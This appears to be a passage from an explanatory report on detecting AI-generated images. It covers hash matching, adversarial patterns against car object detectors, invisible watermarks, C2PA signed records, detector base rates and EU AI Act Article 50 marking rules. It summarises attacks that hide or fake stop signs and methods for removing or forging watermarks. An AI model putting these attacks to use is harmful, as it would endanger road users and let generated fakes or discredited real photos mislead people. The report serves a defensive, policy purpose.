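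A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, so PDQ finds no match even when a new picture closely resembles known ones in subject. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Matching can stop copies of such an image only after someone has found the original, confirmed it and added it to a list.

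For new images, platforms need content classifiers and people to review the uncertain cases. These classifiers should not depend on whether an image is generated, since a platform may have to remove it either way. Matching could also regain some of its value if companies that run generators recorded the fingerprints of their output. Under the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), companies may do this as an optional extra, but it is not sufficient alone, and they should limit how long they keep the records.

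EU law now also restricts the generators. Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has banned the sale of systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

### Driving and surveillance

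Object detectors in cars locate signs, vehicles and pedestrians, while those in surveillance cameras detect whether a person is present. An attacker can try to hide a real object or make a false one appear. Researchers test such attacks digitally, by inserting a pattern into an image file, or physically, by printing the pattern and photographing it, which adds changes of angle, distance and light.

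| Work | Pattern | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | shirt print that hides its wearer | 74% success | 57% success |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) | stickers that hide a stop sign | – | sign missed in over 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors |
| *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2024) | generated pictures that look like stop signs only to machines | 88% detected as stop signs | 73% of printed pictures detected by a Tesla Model 3 |

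The first two patterns were optimised directly against the object detector YOLOv2, without a generative model. Sato and colleagues made their pictures with text-to-image models and needed no search against the target. Their prompts asked for a stop sign but changed the features people rely on, such as the red colour, the eight-sided shape and the word "STOP". In the user study, 93% of participants did not see a stop sign in the pictures that object detectors recognised as stop signs. Object detectors also mistook Kotuliak and colleagues' printed logos for traffic signs, which is further evidence that generated patterns can still fool detectors after printing.

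An object detector's mistake does not always change what a car does. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks always worked against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than academic results suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it.

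If a car remembers each sign it recognizes, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and making it see a false one becomes easier. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. The chance that the sign stays hidden for 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and a single recognition defeats the attack. A pattern that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Real frames resemble each other, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they suggest that false signs deserve more attention than hidden ones. Requiring several consecutive detections and checking the result against a map can reduce the risk, although a map will not include every temporary sign.

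Provenance marks cannot help when a camera photographs a printed pattern, because the photograph itself is genuine. They are more useful when someone submits an image file.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern that a company adds to its generated images so that a matching program can recognise them later. A classical scheme shows the principle. The company keeps a secret list w with one number for each pixel, half of them +1 and half −1. It adds a small multiple α of this list to the pixels x, and the reader later calculates a score s:

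$$x'_i = x_i + \alpha w_i, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x'_i$$

The secret list is unrelated to the picture's content, so the content largely cancels out of the sum. The score is close to 0 without the watermark and close to α with it. Suppose a picture has a million pixels with a standard deviation of 50, and α is 1, a change that nobody can see. Chance variation in the score is then about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so the watermarked picture's score is about 20 times the chance variation. If compression removes three-quarters of the pattern, the score is still about five times the chance variation. If someone crops the picture to 1% of its area, the chance variation rises to about 0.5 and the score is only about twice as large, which is too little to tell confidently whether the watermark is present.

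Google DeepMind's SynthID uses neural networks in place of this formula. As *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains, an encoder adds the watermark to the finished image and a decoder reads it, so the method works with any generator. The operator has to decide which decoder results count as positive and when to give no answer.

A watermark reader looks for a deliberately added pattern, so it works on images from a new generator as long as the generator's maker adds the same watermark. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presented a general removal method, and Saberi and colleagues showed that adding noise to an image and removing it with a diffusion model can erase subtle watermarks. Saberi and colleagues also forged watermarks by blending a watermarked image of pure noise into genuine photographs, which the reader then classified as generated. Someone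 could use the same method to discredit a real photograph.

### Signed records

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. A generator or camera computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if one pixel changes. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the tool and the time, signs the record with a private key and stores it in the file's metadata. A checking program recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the signer's public certificate. Editing software can add a new signed entry that refers to the earlier ones.

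A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. The scene may still be generated, because a signing camera will also sign a photograph of a generated image on a screen. Signing systems can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service, and later revoked its certificates, after a photographer found that a Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken.

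Signed records are easily lost because many programs discard metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as common causes. Since May 2026, OpenAI has therefore combined the C2PA records in its images with SynthID watermarks, which carry less information but are more likely to survive.

| What happens to the image | Signed record | Watermark |
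|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | valid | readable |
| A website strips the metadata | lost | readable |
| Someone takes a screenshot | lost | usually readable |
| Someone crops it to a small part | lost or invalid | may be too weak |
| An attacker tries to remove both | lost | sometimes lost |
| The generator adds no marks | absent | absent |

### Reading marks with a detector and a reviewer

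OpenAI's public checking tool checks images for both marks. A positive result is good evidence that OpenAI's tools produced the image, but OpenAI warns that it doesn't confirm whether the image is accurate, unedited or in the right context. It also doesn't prove fraud, since a customer might have used ChatGPT only to brighten a genuine photograph of a dent.

A missing mark alone does not establish an image's origin, so OpenAI's tool reports no conclusion when it finds none. The image may have lost its metadata, its watermark may have become too weak to detect, or the image may come from an unsupported source or predate the marks. The tool also does not cover images from other companies' generators.

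To estimate the effect of a missing mark, suppose an insurer receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are generated. If 60% of these come from generators whose marks the insurer can read, and the marks survive in 80% of those, the insurer finds 48. Among the 9,952 pictures without a mark, 52 are generated, so a missing mark lowers the chance that a picture is generated from 1% to about 0.5%. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because fraudsters can choose a generator that adds no marks.

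The insurer can then run a detector on the unmarked pictures. If it catches 95% of generated images with a false positive rate of 5%, it finds 49 of the remaining 52 and wrongly flags 495 photographs. The two checks together find 97 of the 100 generated images, but only 9% of the detector's alarms are correct, compared with the 16% calculated earlier without marks, because generated images are rarer among the unmarked pictures. A reviewer should therefore treat a mark and a detector's alarm as very different kinds of evidence, and use outside records to resolve an alarm where possible.

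Bontcheva and colleagues make a similar distinction. Under the Code, a checking service should state, where technically feasible, whether its answer is based on metadata, a watermark or a detector of unmarked images. The Code treats such detectors as not mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so they are optional and companies may restrict the results to verified experts.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

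Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use such systems to make deepfakes must tell viewers they have done so. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add marks. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

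Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rule exempts tools that only assist with ordinary editing and do not substantially change the input. The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

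The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance. It generally requires two marks on each image, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method currently meets all the legal requirements. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, says that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata. Together, the marks must withstand common processing, including screenshots, cropping, and printing and then scanning, as far as technically feasible. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies may rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist.

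Signatories must also make their checking services free for most users. At present, someone with an unmarked picture may have to try each company's tool. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make watermark checks work across companies, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the image that identifies the right tool. When the December deadline passed, the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported that common EU technical standards for marking were still in preparation (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

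By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code, and 103 had signed the part on marking. The European Commission's list for that part includes Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX. It does not include xAI, ByteDance or Alibaba, which make three of the five generators in Succinct Labs' fraud test. Providers that have not signed must still obey Article 50 if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way. The law is also hard to enforce against a fraudster who downloads an open model and runs it at home, where removing the watermarking step may take only a small change to the software.
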